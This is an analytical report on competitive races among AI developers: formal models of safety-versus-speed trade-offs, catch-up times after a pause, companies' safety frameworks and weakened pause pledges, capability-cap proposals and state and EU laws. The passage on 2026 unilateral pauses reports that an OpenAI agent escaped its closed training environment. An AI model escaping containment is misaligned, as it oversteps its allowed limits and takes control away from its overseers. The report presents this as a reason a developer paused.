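No leading AI developer has ever stopped work for months while a rival was catching up, so there is no real case that shows what would happen. Researchers have instead built mathematical models in which developers choose between speed and safety. Most of the numbers in these models are invented, so the models are useful mainly for understanding why a race becomes more or less dangerous.

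### Trading safety for speed

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams competing to build the first very powerful AI. Each team draws a random capability between 0 and a maximum, μ, then chooses a safety level s from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

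Building a working AI is worth 1 to a team, and a disaster is worth 0. If a rival succeeds, the team gets 1 − e, where e measures hostility. At e = 0 a rival's success is worth as much to the team as its own, and at e = 1 it is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose all the teams know one another's capabilities, and the leader is ahead of the runner-up by Δ. To win, the runner-up must choose a safety level below s − Δ, where s is the leader's level. Winning that way is worth almost s − Δ, while letting the leader win is worth (1 − e)s. Undercutting the leader therefore pays whenever s is greater than Δ ÷ e. The leader can prevent it only by keeping its own safety down to

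s = Δ ÷ e.

With maximum hostility, a leader ahead by 0.6 can maintain a safety level of 60%. If a fast newcomer cuts that lead to 0.2, the leader's safety level drops to 20% and the chance of disaster doubles from 40% to 80%, even if the newcomer never wins.

The formulas that Armstrong and colleagues derived give the following chances of disaster when μ is 2:

| Teams | Hostility (e) | Teams know nothing | Each team knows its own capability | All teams know every capability |
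|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 | 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |

In this model, the danger increases with the number of teams, the hostility between them, and how much they know about their positions in the race. A team that doesn't know its position can't tell whether cutting corners would change the result.

Adding teams can, however, make the race slightly safer if capability matters a great deal and each team knows only its own capability. With μ at 4 and hostility at 0.5, the risk is 4.7% with two teams and 4.0% with five. Only weak teams take large risks in this case, and a weak team is less likely to win against four rivals than against one.

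All the teams in this model care equally about safety, so a team becomes careless only because of its position in the race. The model therefore can't represent a newcomer that would neglect safety even with a comfortable lead. It also treats the race as a single decision, so it can't represent a team catching up over time.

### What rivals know and how much a small lead matters

Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, kept the same trade-off but let luck affect the outcome of a race between two countries. The chance that the country with the higher score wins is

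1 ÷ (1 + exp(−m × lead in score)),

where m is the decisiveness of the race. With a lead of 0.2, the stronger side wins 55% of the time if m is 1, 77% if m is 6 and 98% if m is 20. More decisive races are usually more dangerous, because a small sacrifice of safety then buys a large increase in the chance of winning.

When the two sides learn each other's capabilities, both compete less if the gap is large and cut corners on safety if it is small. In the main example, sharing this information is safer than secrecy when m is below about 6 and more dangerous when m is higher.

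A newcomer that everyone knows to be far behind therefore does little harm to the leaders' safety, but the danger grows as it visibly closes the gap. In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, another model of competing states, a laggard with little capability likewise does not use a risky technology until it has caught up. This result offers little reassurance about an entrant with as many chips as the leaders.

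It is harder to say how decisive the race between AI companies is. Emery-Xu and colleagues expect high decisiveness when a technology builds on an existing one and competitors know how resources turn into results. A newcomer that applies known methods to purchased chips fits that description. But customers can switch to a better model within weeks, so a company that finishes a month behind has not lost permanently.

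Secrecy can also lead a country to race because it wrongly believes it is behind. In the late 1950s the US Air Force thought the Soviet Union was far ahead in long-range missiles, and the United States built its own as fast as it could. By 1961 the United States had 40 and the Soviet Union had four. AI companies could make the same mistake about rivals' unreleased models.

Armstrong and colleagues assumed that only the winner's AI could cause a disaster. Emery-Xu and colleagues also let the loser's safety matter, which fits AI companies better because the runner-up builds a powerful model too. This makes the race more dangerous, because each side bears more risk that it can't control and gets less benefit from its own precautions. In their formula for countries that don't know their own capability, if hostility is 0.9, both sides choose a safety level 45% lower when the winner's and loser's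 safety matter equally than when only the winner's matters.

There is a little evidence that people behave this way. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), participants who were behind tended to choose the unsafe option more often, and they responded to their opponent's earlier choices. But volunteers in a game don't face the lawsuits or pressure from customers that restrain a company.

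### How long a halted leader stays ahead

Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, added time to the problem. A leading country is ahead of a follower by a gap G, on a scale that runs from 0, where AI can automate machine learning engineering, to 1, where it surpasses human scientists in every field. Each month the follower advances by

a + dG,

where a is the speed of its own research and dG is what it gains by diffusion, the spread of the leader's methods. The diffusion rate d is the fraction of the gap that this closes each month.

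Now suppose the leader halts, and a and d stay constant. Call the follower's speed v, so v = a + dG. The gap shrinks at speed v, and v therefore falls at a rate of d times v. Anything that loses a constant fraction of itself declines exponentially. The follower starts at speed a + dG and has slowed to a when the gap reaches zero, because by then it has nothing left to copy. The time this takes is

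T = (1 ÷ d) × ln((a + dG) ÷ a) = (1 ÷ d) × ln(1 + dG ÷ a).

Gan's inputs are a = 0.001616, d = 0.1063 and G = 0.0585. At the start, diffusion contributes almost four times as much as the follower's own research, and the formula gives a catch-up time of about 15 months. In the full model, the follower's research also speeds up because the follower acquires more chips and its AI becomes more useful for research. This shortens the catch-up time to 12 months.

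The 12-month catch-up time is an assumption, since Gan chose a and d to produce it. The figure comes from the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, which put the American lead over China at four to eight months and guessed that China would need about a year to catch up if the United States halted. Gan used a lag of six months, which implies that 81% of the follower's initial progress comes from diffusion. That share depends heavily on these guesses. In the constant-speed version, a 12-month catch-up time implies a share of 94% if the lag is four months and 58% if it is eight.

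The formula shows how much Second Thoughts' argument could matter. In Gan's constant-speed model, a follower that keeps pace with a moving leader reaches the leader's present level after exactly its lag. If followers that copy slow down when the leaders do, they would take longer than that to catch a leader that has halted. The five or six months that Chinese developers have taken to match particular American models therefore don't show how long they would need if the leaders stopped.

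Doubling either the diffusion rate or the follower's own research speed would cut the 15 months to about ten. Gan assumes that research speed rises with the square root of compute, so a follower would need four times as many chips to double its own research speed.

### A follower with the leader's compute

Gan's standard follower does only as much research of its own as 1.7% of the leader's compute would support. A late entrant with abundant compute is in a very different position. Gan also calculated catch-up times for followers that do more of their own research and copy less, all of them starting six months behind:

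| Follower's own research, as a share of the leader's compute | Initial progress from diffusion | Catch-up time if the leader halts (months) | After both have paused for 12 months | After both have paused for 24 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7% | 81% | 12.0 | 8.6 | 5.7 |
| About 7% | 61% | 9.1 | 5.9 | 3.6 |
| About 18% | 41% | 7.6 | 4.6 | 2.6 |
| 50% | None | 6.0 | 3.3 | 1.7 |
| 100% | None | 4.4 | 2.4 | 1.2 |

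In the model, a follower with the leader's compute catches up in 4.4 months instead of 12, without copying anything. It progresses faster because compute doubles every six months, which gives it twice as many chips as the leader had at the same stage. If it also copied at Gan's original diffusion rate, the same equations would give about 3.7 months.

A follower with half the leader's compute repeats the leader's last six months exactly, so it catches a leader that has stopped in a time equal to its lag. A follower that has less compute and relies on copying to keep pace takes longer than its lag, while one with more compute takes less time. For a careful company, planning a pause as long as its measured lead is therefore cautious if its rivals are short of chips, but reckless if one of them has as many chips as it does.

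For a follower that copies nothing, the catch-up time in months is

T = 12 × log₂(1 + (1 − 2^(−L ÷ 12)) ÷ √c),

where L is its lag in months and c is its compute relative to the leader's. With equal compute, a follower that is a year behind needs seven months, and one that is two years behind needs just under ten.

These times are too short for a real newcomer, because the formula assumes that the follower already has a working research organisation and uses its chips as well as the leader does. If an entrant has as much compute as the leader but gets only a quarter as much out of it, c is 0.25 and the time to catch up from six months behind rises from 4.4 to 8 months. xAI's difficulties with its clusters and training software suggest that such losses are realistic.

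A leader can also slow down without stopping. If it advances at speed n, the gap approaches (n − a) ÷ d, and the follower never overtakes as long as n is at least a. Against Gan's standard follower, the leader could cut capability research from 50% of its compute to about 0.86% and still stay ahead indefinitely. Against a follower with equal compute, it would need the full 50%, so it could slow down only for a while, unless it was close enough to the top of the scale to get there before the follower passed.

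Gan mainly studies an agreement under which both sides pause. Chips keep accumulating during the pause, so a follower that secretly resumes after a year needs less time to catch up, even though the visible gap has not changed. Deterring a follower with as much compute as the leader takes about 2.7 times as much monitoring as deterring the standard follower. In Gan's example, that much monitoring costs more than the two sides would be willing to pay, but they could begin an agreement if monitoring cost half as much.

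### Why slowing one leader can increase the total risk

In the same model, each country's most advanced AI creates some risk of catastrophe every month. Part of the risk comes from having the system and part from making it stronger. Safety research reduces both. A year of this research cuts the leader's later risk to 36% of what it would otherwise be. The follower learns half as fast, so a year of its research cuts its risk only to about 60%.

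The table shows the chance of catastrophe under different policies for the leader when the follower races. The danger ends when either country reaches the top of the scale. Some rows don't add up exactly because of rounding.

| Leader's policy | Risk from the leader's AI | Risk from the follower's AI | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full speed | 67% | 13% | 80% |
| A 12-month pause at the start, spent on safety research | 19% | 10% | 29% |
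| 5% of compute on capability research and 25% on safety throughout | 11% | 31% | 41% |
| Only older AI models may assist with AI research | 51% | 36% | 87% |
| A ceiling on the leader's monthly risk | 49% | 47% | 97% |

The last two policies reduce the risk from the leader's own AI but increase the total risk. Without a follower, they would lower the leader's risk from 75% to 68% and 65%. Both slow the leader mostly near the top of the scale, where each extra month is most dangerous. The follower keeps racing and catches up, so two very capable systems exist at once, and one of them has had much less safety research. The pause at the start works better because the leader waits while the risk is low, then restarts with more safety knowledge and more chips.

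The AI Futures Project argues instead that slowing down late is more valuable, because more capable AI could help with safety research. Gan's model leaves that benefit out, since a month of safety research produces the same amount of knowledge at every capability level. If late months were much more productive, the ranking could change. The result is therefore a good reason to check what followers are doing before slowing down, but a weak argument against ever slowing down late.

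The results also depend on the danger ending when the first country finishes, for example because the winner uses its AI to protect everyone from the other country's AI. If the follower's AI stays dangerous until the follower finishes too, the total risk is 99% at full speed and 94% after the best pause. The risk ceiling then no longer makes things worse, but only because catastrophe is almost certain with or without it.

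None of these percentages is a forecast. The 75% risk for a leader at full speed comes from an example by the AI Futures Project, which said it was highly uncertain about how hard the problem is.

### From countries to companies

The catch-up formula applies to any leader and follower, but its inputs would differ for companies. Methods probably spread faster between two American companies than between the United States and China, because staff can change jobs and companies share suppliers. A leading company also faces several followers at once, and the fastest one determines how long the leader can pause.

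Gan also assumes that a leader's stock of chips keeps growing during a pause. A country could arrange that, but a company that stops improving its products may lose the customers and investors who pay for its chips. The company would then have less room to slow down than a country has in the model.

A companion paper, *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026), models companies directly. Each company chooses how much compute to use for capability research. Arriving earlier improves its chance of winning the market, but a catastrophe caused by any company ruins them all. Each company therefore gets the full benefit of its own speed but takes only part of the danger into account.

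In the model, a new entrant increases both capability research and the risk of catastrophe. With two companies, each spends 11% of its compute on capability research, and the risk is 53%. With three, each spends 50% and the risk is 75%. With four, each spends 95%, the upper limit, and the risk is 81%. Research increases because each company has one more rival to take customers from and takes into account a smaller share of the common danger. These results assume that the overall risk at a given pace doesn't depend on the number of companies. If every new company adds its own risk instead, companies may respond to an entrant by slowing down, though the total risk still rises in the cases Gan calculated.

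In Gan's model of three companies, one careful company does little to reduce the risk on its own. If it almost stops its capability research, the other two cut theirs only from 50% of compute to 35%, and the risk falls from 75% to 57%. A rule that held all three to the same low level would reduce the risk to 6%. However, the companies in the model are identical, so it doesn't cover a careful leader with a less careful follower.

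In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) model a race between two companies in which one is ahead and can respond to the other over time. Safety research advances at a steady pace, and danger begins when the most capable AI gets ahead of that research. In the cooperative outcome, the company that is behind always races. The leader slows to the pace of safety research, or stops if its AI is already ahead of that research, and lets the follower catch up. Both then hold back. The leader accepts the loss of its lead because it expects the follower to stop racing once they are level.

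A careless entrant would break that bargain by continuing to race. In one example, slowing down until such a rival catches up earns the leader about 1.5% less than racing from the start, so the leader races. Whether restraint can last depends on the level of risk. When risk is low, companies race. At intermediate levels, racing and restraint are both stable, and which one occurs depends on the companies' expectations. When risk is high enough, the leader gains by holding back for a while even if its rival never slows down. A fast and careless entrant is therefore most harmful at intermediate risk, where it can turn a cooperative outcome into a race.

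Cooperation is even harder if companies can hide their models until release. A company that breaks the agreement can then build a larger lead before its rivals notice and react. At intermediate levels of risk, companies keep holding back only if this delay is short enough.

### If safety methods spread as easily as capabilities

Gan's standard follower copies the leader's capability methods but none of its safety methods. Gan also tested what happens if it does better on safety, using the harsher assumption that the follower's AI stays dangerous until the follower finishes:

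| Leader's policy | Follower learns about safety half as fast as the leader | Follower learns as fast as the leader | Follower learns half as fast but also adopts half of the leader's safety progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full speed | 99% | 94% | 94% |
| Longest pause that keeps the lead, with safety research | 94% | 62% | 47% |
| 7.7% of compute on capability research and 25% on safety | 90% | 51% | 35% |

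Sharing safety methods barely helps while the leader races, because the leader has had little time to discover any. After a long pause, sharing them halves the total risk. A careful leader's pause mainly reduces the risk from its own AI, but if the leader shares what it learns, the pause also makes the follower safer. Some of that benefit would remain even if the follower later took the lead.

Followers have less reason to copy safety methods than capability methods, though. A better training method makes a company's models more competitive, while a safety method may use compute or delay a release. xAI may have improved its safeguards partly to win business customers, but there is no market yet for methods of controlling far more capable AI. Even if distillation made a follower's model somewhat more cautious, the company wouldn't learn from it how to test its next model for new dangers.

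Companies may also use some of the added safety to go faster. In Gan's model of three companies, making safety research 25% more productive would cut the risk from 75% to 63% if no company changed its pace. Instead, the companies raise the share of compute they use for capability research from 50% to 61%, and the risk falls only to 66%. For the larger improvements Gan tried, faster racing cancelled 26% to 34% of the benefit.

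In this model, if companies published every capability method immediately, none could get ahead by working faster, so all of them would slow to the pace they would have chosen together. But in practice, companies publish late and leave much out. A leader that published on its own would also give a compute-rich newcomer the methods it lacks.

Selective sharing avoids some of that problem. *The IAEA Solution* models a technology competition in which the leader shares some discoveries with a laggard that agrees not to pursue a dangerous technology. The pact can be self-enforcing because the laggard has something to lose by breaking it. But when the rewards for being first are high, the pact works only for some sizes of the gap between leader and laggard. A newcomer that is catching up quickly on its own would have less to gain from such an offer with each passing month.

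## Whether safety norms among developers survive a new rival

Several leading AI developers have said in their safety policies what they might do if a less careful rival caught up, mostly reserving the right to relax their own requirements. Some of their leaders argue that a careful company can instead lead its rivals to adopt its standards, and events in 2025 and 2026 partly test that claim.

### What the developers promised

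OpenAI made the oldest promise of this kind in its 2018 charter. If a safety-conscious project came close to building artificial general intelligence first, OpenAI would stop competing with it and start helping. OpenAI was vaguer in a later statement of principles, where it expected periods of working with governments and other developers to solve serious safety problems before going further. OpenAI doesn't say in either document what it would do about a careless rival.

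The companies' safety frameworks come closer to an answer:

| Developer | Policy | How rivals' conduct matters |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Responsible Scaling Policy, October 2024 version | Anthropic might lower its required safeguards if another developer passed a danger threshold, or was about to, without equivalent ones |
| Google DeepMind | Frontier Safety Framework, February 2025 version | Google's adoption of the protocols may depend on whether other developers adopt similar ones |
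| Meta | Frontier AI Framework, February 2025 | Meta sets its thresholds by whether a model would "uniquely" enable a catastrophe, which is harder to show once rivals offer similar models |
| OpenAI | Preparedness Framework, April 2025 version | OpenAI may adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards |

OpenAI attached the most conditions. It would first confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment, check that it did not meaningfully add to the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's. Anthropic promised to acknowledge the overall danger and press the US government to regulate. Google's clause was the most open-ended.

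The usual argument for such clauses is that once one dangerous model is available, a second adds little danger. This is fairly convincing for misuse, because someone who wants help with a weapon needs only one model that will provide it, so strict safeguards on the others do less good. It is much less convincing for loss of control. Each company's AI could escape control separately, so a careful company has no reason to think its own precautions matter less when a rival is reckless.

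A late entrant can trigger a clause like OpenAI's by releasing a model above the danger threshold, even if that model is behind the frontier. If the leader crosses the threshold in January and the entrant is six months behind, the leader may relax its stricter safeguards from July.

The people who would apply these clauses also run the business. The Future of Life Institute's reviewers criticised OpenAI because its leadership can overrule its internal safety advisers. They also found it unclear who at Google DeepMind could stop a release without the executives' agreement.

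### The retreat from promises to pause

In July 2026 the same reviewers concluded that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or abandoned pledges to pause on their own if their models approached a danger threshold. They called this a "moving goalpost" and argued that it had undermined safety frameworks throughout the industry. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* noted that the institute has long campaigned for aggressive action on AI risk and that several reviewers share its worries. Those views could affect how much harm the reviewers saw in the changes, but they matter less for whether the changes happened, since anyone can compare the old and new policies.

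Anthropic's change is the clearest. Its February 2026 policy replaced an earlier commitment to pause with a promise to delay development only if Anthropic believes both that it is leading the race and that the risk of catastrophe is significant. The promise would therefore no longer apply if a newcomer caught up with Anthropic, regardless of the newcomer's safety practices.

OpenAI's first framework, from December 2023, allowed the company to keep developing a model only if its risk after safeguards was "high" or lower. The 2025 version added the clause about rivals. That clause may not last, since OpenAI announced in August 2026 that it would rewrite its safety rules. In its first framework, Meta promised to stop developing a model if the risk was critical and Meta could not reduce it.

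The reasons differ. The reviewers reported that some of the four companies had cited competitors' conduct, which implies that others had not. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), gives broader reasons for opposing a halt to AI development. He calls a halt infeasible and undesirable because he thinks authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, its benefits are great, and developers can build it safely.

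### Did rivals cause the retreat?

A company that blames its rivals for a weaker pledge may be telling the truth, or it may be using them as an excuse. Anthropic warned early on that it might revise its commitments if others did not match them. This counts in its favour, because it had no broken promise to explain at the time and so was evidently worried about rivals from the start.

But if competition weakened Anthropic's pledge, the pressure probably came from other relatively careful developers rather than from a careless newcomer. In February 2026, xAI was still about six points behind the best public model on the ECI. Anthropic's closest competitors were OpenAI and Google, which had the next-best safety grades.

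Another possible explanation is that Anthropic expected to need to break its promise soon. In the same month that it loosened the promise, its staff got access to Claude Mythos Preview, which was probably about two months ahead of the best public model. Public evidence doesn't show which motive the company had, and it may have had both.

OpenAI added its clause three months after DeepSeek released R1 and two months after Grok 3 came out. The timing fits the idea that new rivals prompted the clause, but a company revising its policy in early 2025 would have had many other reasons to do so. There is even less evidence that new rivals influenced Google and Meta.

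Internal records from the time of each decision would be better evidence, as would a company tightening its policy again when its rivals fell back. In November 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI had both recently slowed some of their work, even though they were about level on the ECI. Close competition evidently doesn't always make companies less careful, although the two companies' models had also become more alarming by then.

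### The case that leaders raise standards

Amodei calls his strategy a "race to the top". A leading company shows that careful practices are compatible with success, and its competitors copy them because they want the same staff, customers and reputation. The leading company also publishes its safety methods for others to use.

He gives the most detail about recruiting. When recruits choose Anthropic because of some responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. Almost every time, he writes, those companies became much more interested in the practice after a few recruits did so. He adds that customers and the media sometimes have a similar effect. He names no practice or company, so outsiders can't check the claim, and he has an obvious interest in making it.

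Amodei admits that the strategy has a drawback. A company does more to improve its rivals' practices when it leads, but leading also speeds up the whole field. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, concludes that Anthropic is drawing its rivals into two races, one towards superintelligence and one towards better practices. He thinks the benefit doesn't justify the harm because even Anthropic's practices are inadequate. He also suspects that some recruits cite a safety practice mainly to fit in at Anthropic, which would lead its competitors to overestimate how much recruits care about such practices.

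The best recent example in Amodei's favour is the spread of embedded evaluators, outside experts who work inside a company with access much like an employee's. In September 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) argued for slowing the improvement of AI models, and Anthropic committed to hosting such evaluators. *'We Are Unapologetically On Team Humanity'* (Kanchwala) reported that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, responded to the calls for a slower pace by backing independent auditors. By mid-November OpenAI had announced its own agreements with four organisations. A White House accord had called for similar steps, so Anthropic's example was not the only pressure on OpenAI. And this norm spread between the two companies that already had the best safety grades.

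Staff can carry norms to less careful companies too. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, reported in July that employees had signed a statement asking the US government to help build the tools for a slowdown. Anthropic endorsed it, and Mowshowitz reports in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* that Amodei and several co-founders signed. Meta's staff took part, which suggests that concern about safety extends beyond the three leaders. But SpaceX, which Nolan's headline doesn't mention, may be harder to influence this way, because the researchers who care most about safety are less likely to work there, and only employees can threaten to leave. The signatories also asked for government help, which implies that they didn't expect good examples to be enough.

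### What Meta and xAI copied

Publishing a safety framework is the norm that spread furthest. Anthropic published the first in September 2023, OpenAI followed that December, and Google DeepMind followed in May 2024. Later that month, at a summit in Seoul, 16 companies promised to publish frameworks by the next summit, in February 2025. They included Meta, xAI, Mistral and Z.ai (then called Zhipu AI).

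Meta published its framework that month and xAI published a draft, so two newer competitors had adopted a practice that a smaller, more cautious company had begun only 17 months before. They might have waited much longer without the summit, since both published within days of the deadline. xAI's draft also left important limits blank.

Mistral and Z.ai made the same promise, but the reviewers found no published framework from either in 2026, so a leader's example and a public deadline were not enough to make every company publish one. Mistral also rejects part of the norm. It told Axios that the safety index penalises open models, and that a few companies deciding in private what is safe for everyone is itself a risk. A developer with these views won't adopt practices like Anthropic's just because its competitors do.

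Later improvements also have mixed causes. Meta's first framework covered cyberattacks and chemical and biological weapons, and by mid-2026 the reviewers credited the company with provisions on loss of control. Meta, xAI and the leaders all expanded their frameworks as legal deadlines approached in the United States and Europe. Meta and xAI probably modeled their frameworks on the leaders' but wrote them in large part because of pressure from governments.

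Meta also copied the promise to stop and, like the others, has since weakened it. A leader's example can strengthen or weaken other companies' commitments. If Anthropic gives up a unilateral pledge, a less careful company will find it easier to give up its own.

### The case that the least careful rival sets the limit

The opposing view is that no company will slow down by more than its most reckless credible competitor allows. A company can adopt easy practices, such as publishing a framework or admitting evaluators, but it can't stop for six months if a rival would use the time to pass it. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) described this as the industry's common view in July: a slowdown may be necessary, but no company can risk one alone.

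The companies' requests that summer fit this view. Anthropic, OpenAI and the head of Google DeepMind had all endorsed the option of a pause, but none offered to go first. According to the reviewers, every endorsement depended on well-resourced companies in several countries, including China, stopping together on identical terms that others could verify.

But companies soon took steps on their own. On 18 August OpenAI announced a two-week pause of some reinforcement learning. From 20 September to 1 October it stopped training and testing its most capable models after one of its AI agents escaped its closed training environment. In November Anthropic delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, until January, to improve its security and the model's alignment. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei as saying that no incident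 had prompted the delay. Amodei called six weeks very substantial in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

SpaceX released Grok 4.7 the day after OpenAI's September pause began, and Meta and Google released new models in October. None of the three companies visibly slowed down in response to the pause, although these models must have been in development long before it. OpenAI resumed after eleven days, and by mid-November its GPT-6.2 Astra was about level with the best model.

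These pauses disprove the strongest version of the argument, that competition prevents any restraint. They are much weaker evidence of whether a company would accept a serious loss. OpenAI said the September pause came at a "real competitive cost", but at the frontier's pace of 14 ECI points a year, eleven days of progress amount to about 0.4 points, which is too small a difference for the index to detect. OpenAI also had an urgent reason to stop, because it had just lost control of an agent.

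Anthropic's delay probably cost it even less time. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, gave estimates from the AI Futures Project's model of AI progress:

| Step | Estimated delay to dangerous or highly capable AI |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's six-week delay to pretraining | 2–3 days |
| Anthropic's 14-day wait before it uses a new model to improve later ones, if it kept this up | 2–4 weeks |
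| A 60–90-day wait required by law, as Amodei proposes | 2–5 months |

The pretraining delay has so little effect because the rest of the company's research continues. Lifland thinks the model slightly understates the effect. The estimates are medians with wide uncertainty. The ranges in the second and third rows cover two milestones: full automation of AI research, and then of nearly all office work.

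Leading developers' voluntary safety steps have each taken days or weeks, well within their lead over late entrants with abundant compute, who are typically several months behind. The two sides disagree about what a leader would do if it had to choose between keeping a promise and keeping its lead, and nobody has yet seen a leader face that choice.

### A shared limit on capability

On 30 November, a few hours after Amodei announced Anthropic's delay, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed a way around the problem in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They called for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. In *Does intelligence need a hard cap?*, Newton (2026) found people already debating a cap on models' intelligence at a conference in Berkeley in early October.

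Altman and Brockman argue that careful companies will fall behind without shared rules. They propose limits on how much smarter than people AI can get, and they want every frontier developer to commit to giving up superintelligence if the alternative is losing human control. The first limit should depend on whether people can still monitor what the models do. The limits could rise as safety methods and human abilities improve, and a company would have to demonstrate adequate safeguards before passing each one. But Constantin (2026) notes in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that they did not say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the rules.

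They suggested measuring capability by perplexity, following an essay that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had published on 22 November. A language model assigns a probability to each word fragment that might come next. If p is the probability it gave to the fragment that actually came next, then

loss = average of −ln(p), and perplexity = e^loss.

The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026) reported that OpenAI tests its models on private computer code kept out of their training data. GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99, or a perplexity of 2.7, which means that on average it was as uncertain as if it were choosing among 2.7 equally likely fragments. Lower numbers on both measures mean better predictions. OpenAI's models began solving open problems in mathematics at a loss of about 0.76, or a perplexity of 2.1.

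Publishing these figures was a small test of whether a company would accept a disadvantage for the sake of a common standard. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Pachocki's admission that the figures give competitors a clearer picture of OpenAI's position. Anthropic responded in kind twelve days later, on 4 December, when its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, published the company's own loss curve in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) and offered to work on shared measures.

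Kaplan also objected that loss misses much of what makes a model capable, that companies could easily game a limit based on it, and that such a limit would push them towards more reinforcement learning, which "may be a more dangerous path". Loss measures a model before any reinforcement learning, so it leaves out the gains from that training. By Kaplan's figures, OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 both had a loss of about 0.904, but they scored 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's capability index. If points on that index are comparable to those on Epoch AI's, which gives o1 almost the same score, the difference equals more than a year of frontier progress.

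OpenAI's and Anthropic's loss figures can't be compared either, because each company tests its models on its own code. A limit of 0.70 at one might be stricter or looser than 0.70 at the other. Kaplan suggested using embedded evaluators as an outside check, which OpenAI's essays had left out.

### What if one developer refused?

No public response from Google, Meta, SpaceX or a Chinese developer was known by 7 December. A week is too short to treat silence as a refusal, and there are some hints about how they might respond. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, had already said he would support a pause, and in July he published his own proposal for regulating the frontier. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reported that month that Mark Zuckerberg was working on a memo too. SpaceX is harder to predict. The reviewers found that xAI's leaders sounded more reassuring about safety than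 the company's commercial conduct and position on legislation justified, but they said the same of OpenAI and Google DeepMind.

A late entrant's refusal to respect a limit would be hard to recognise at first, because a limit near the leaders' present level wouldn't restrict a company six months behind. The entrant could promise to respect the limit without giving anything up, then break its word once it reached that level. The leaders would be holding back while every follower with enough compute caught up.

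A limit on perplexity would slow the leaders without stopping them. Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, estimated that among open-weight reasoning models with the same perplexity, ECI scores have risen 52% as fast as the open-weight frontier, with a 95% confidence interval of 35% to 75%. The improvement comes from work after pretraining. If the leaders obeyed a limit and the same percentages applied to them, a refuser that started 7 points behind and improved by 14 points a year would draw level in about a year:

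| Share of normal progress that continues under the limit | Leaders' pace (points a year) | Time for the refuser to draw level |
|---|---|---|
| 35% | 4.9 | 9 months |
| 52% | 7.3 | 12 months |
| 75% | 10.5 | 24 months |

The more a limit slows the leaders, the sooner a developer that refuses it will catch up. Ivanov doubts that the estimate applies directly to closed models under a real cap, because companies would put more effort into the methods it still allowed. If they did, the limit would slow the leaders less.

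The scheme therefore needs a better measure and a rule for what happens when a capable developer rejects the limit. If the limit then lapses, the least careful company can end it for everyone. Keeping it in force would require the careful companies to let that developer pass them. A compromise would keep the limit until the developer came within, say, three months of it. But the others would have to know how good its unreleased models were, and a company that rejects the limit is unlikely to let evaluators in. The remaining option is for governments to impose the limit on everyone, which OpenAI and Anthropic both seem to be working towards. OpenAI has called for shared standards on when development should slow or stop, and expects models from around the world, including open ones, to come closer to today's frontier.

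Chinese developers may not be free to commit to safety norms on their own. The reviewers criticised Z.ai, Alibaba and DeepSeek for leaving questions of extreme risk entirely to their government, so an agreement that included them would probably have to go through Beijing. Amodei wants the United States to seek cooperation with China on safety while keeping its export controls. Lifland would go further and have the United States pause AI research first, to show China that it is serious, and then try to negotiate a joint slowdown. If the talks failed and China was determined to race, he would have the United States resume research as slowly as it could without losing the lead.

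## Which laws and controls would reach a new entrant

Only governments can bind a developer that rejects its rivals' standards. California, New York, Illinois and the European Union all have laws that would cover a newcomer with a large enough training run. But the three states' main duties and all their fines apply only to companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue, and a newcomer could reach the frontier before it earns that much.

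### Whom the laws cover

California's *SB 53* (2025) defines a frontier developer as anyone who has trained, or started to train, a general-purpose model using more than 10²⁶ operations, counting any later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. A *large* frontier developer also had gross revenue above $500 million in the preceding calendar year, including its affiliates' revenue. An affiliate is any person or company that controls the developer, that the developer controls, or that shares its controlling owner.

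The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) use the same compute and revenue thresholds. The EU's AI Act has a lower compute threshold and no revenue threshold. A model that took more than 10²⁵ operations to train counts as posing "systemic risk" unless its developer can show otherwise. According to *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025), the Commission, the EU's executive, can also designate models as posing systemic risk.

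| | California | New York | Illinois | EU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Over 10²⁶ | Over 10²⁶ | Over 10²⁶ | Over 10²⁵ |
| Revenue test for the main duties | Over $500 million | Over $500 million | Over $500 million | None |
| Start | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027; frameworks and audits from January 2028 | Duties from August 2025; enforcement from August 2026 |
| Deadline for reporting serious incidents | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours | Without undue delay |
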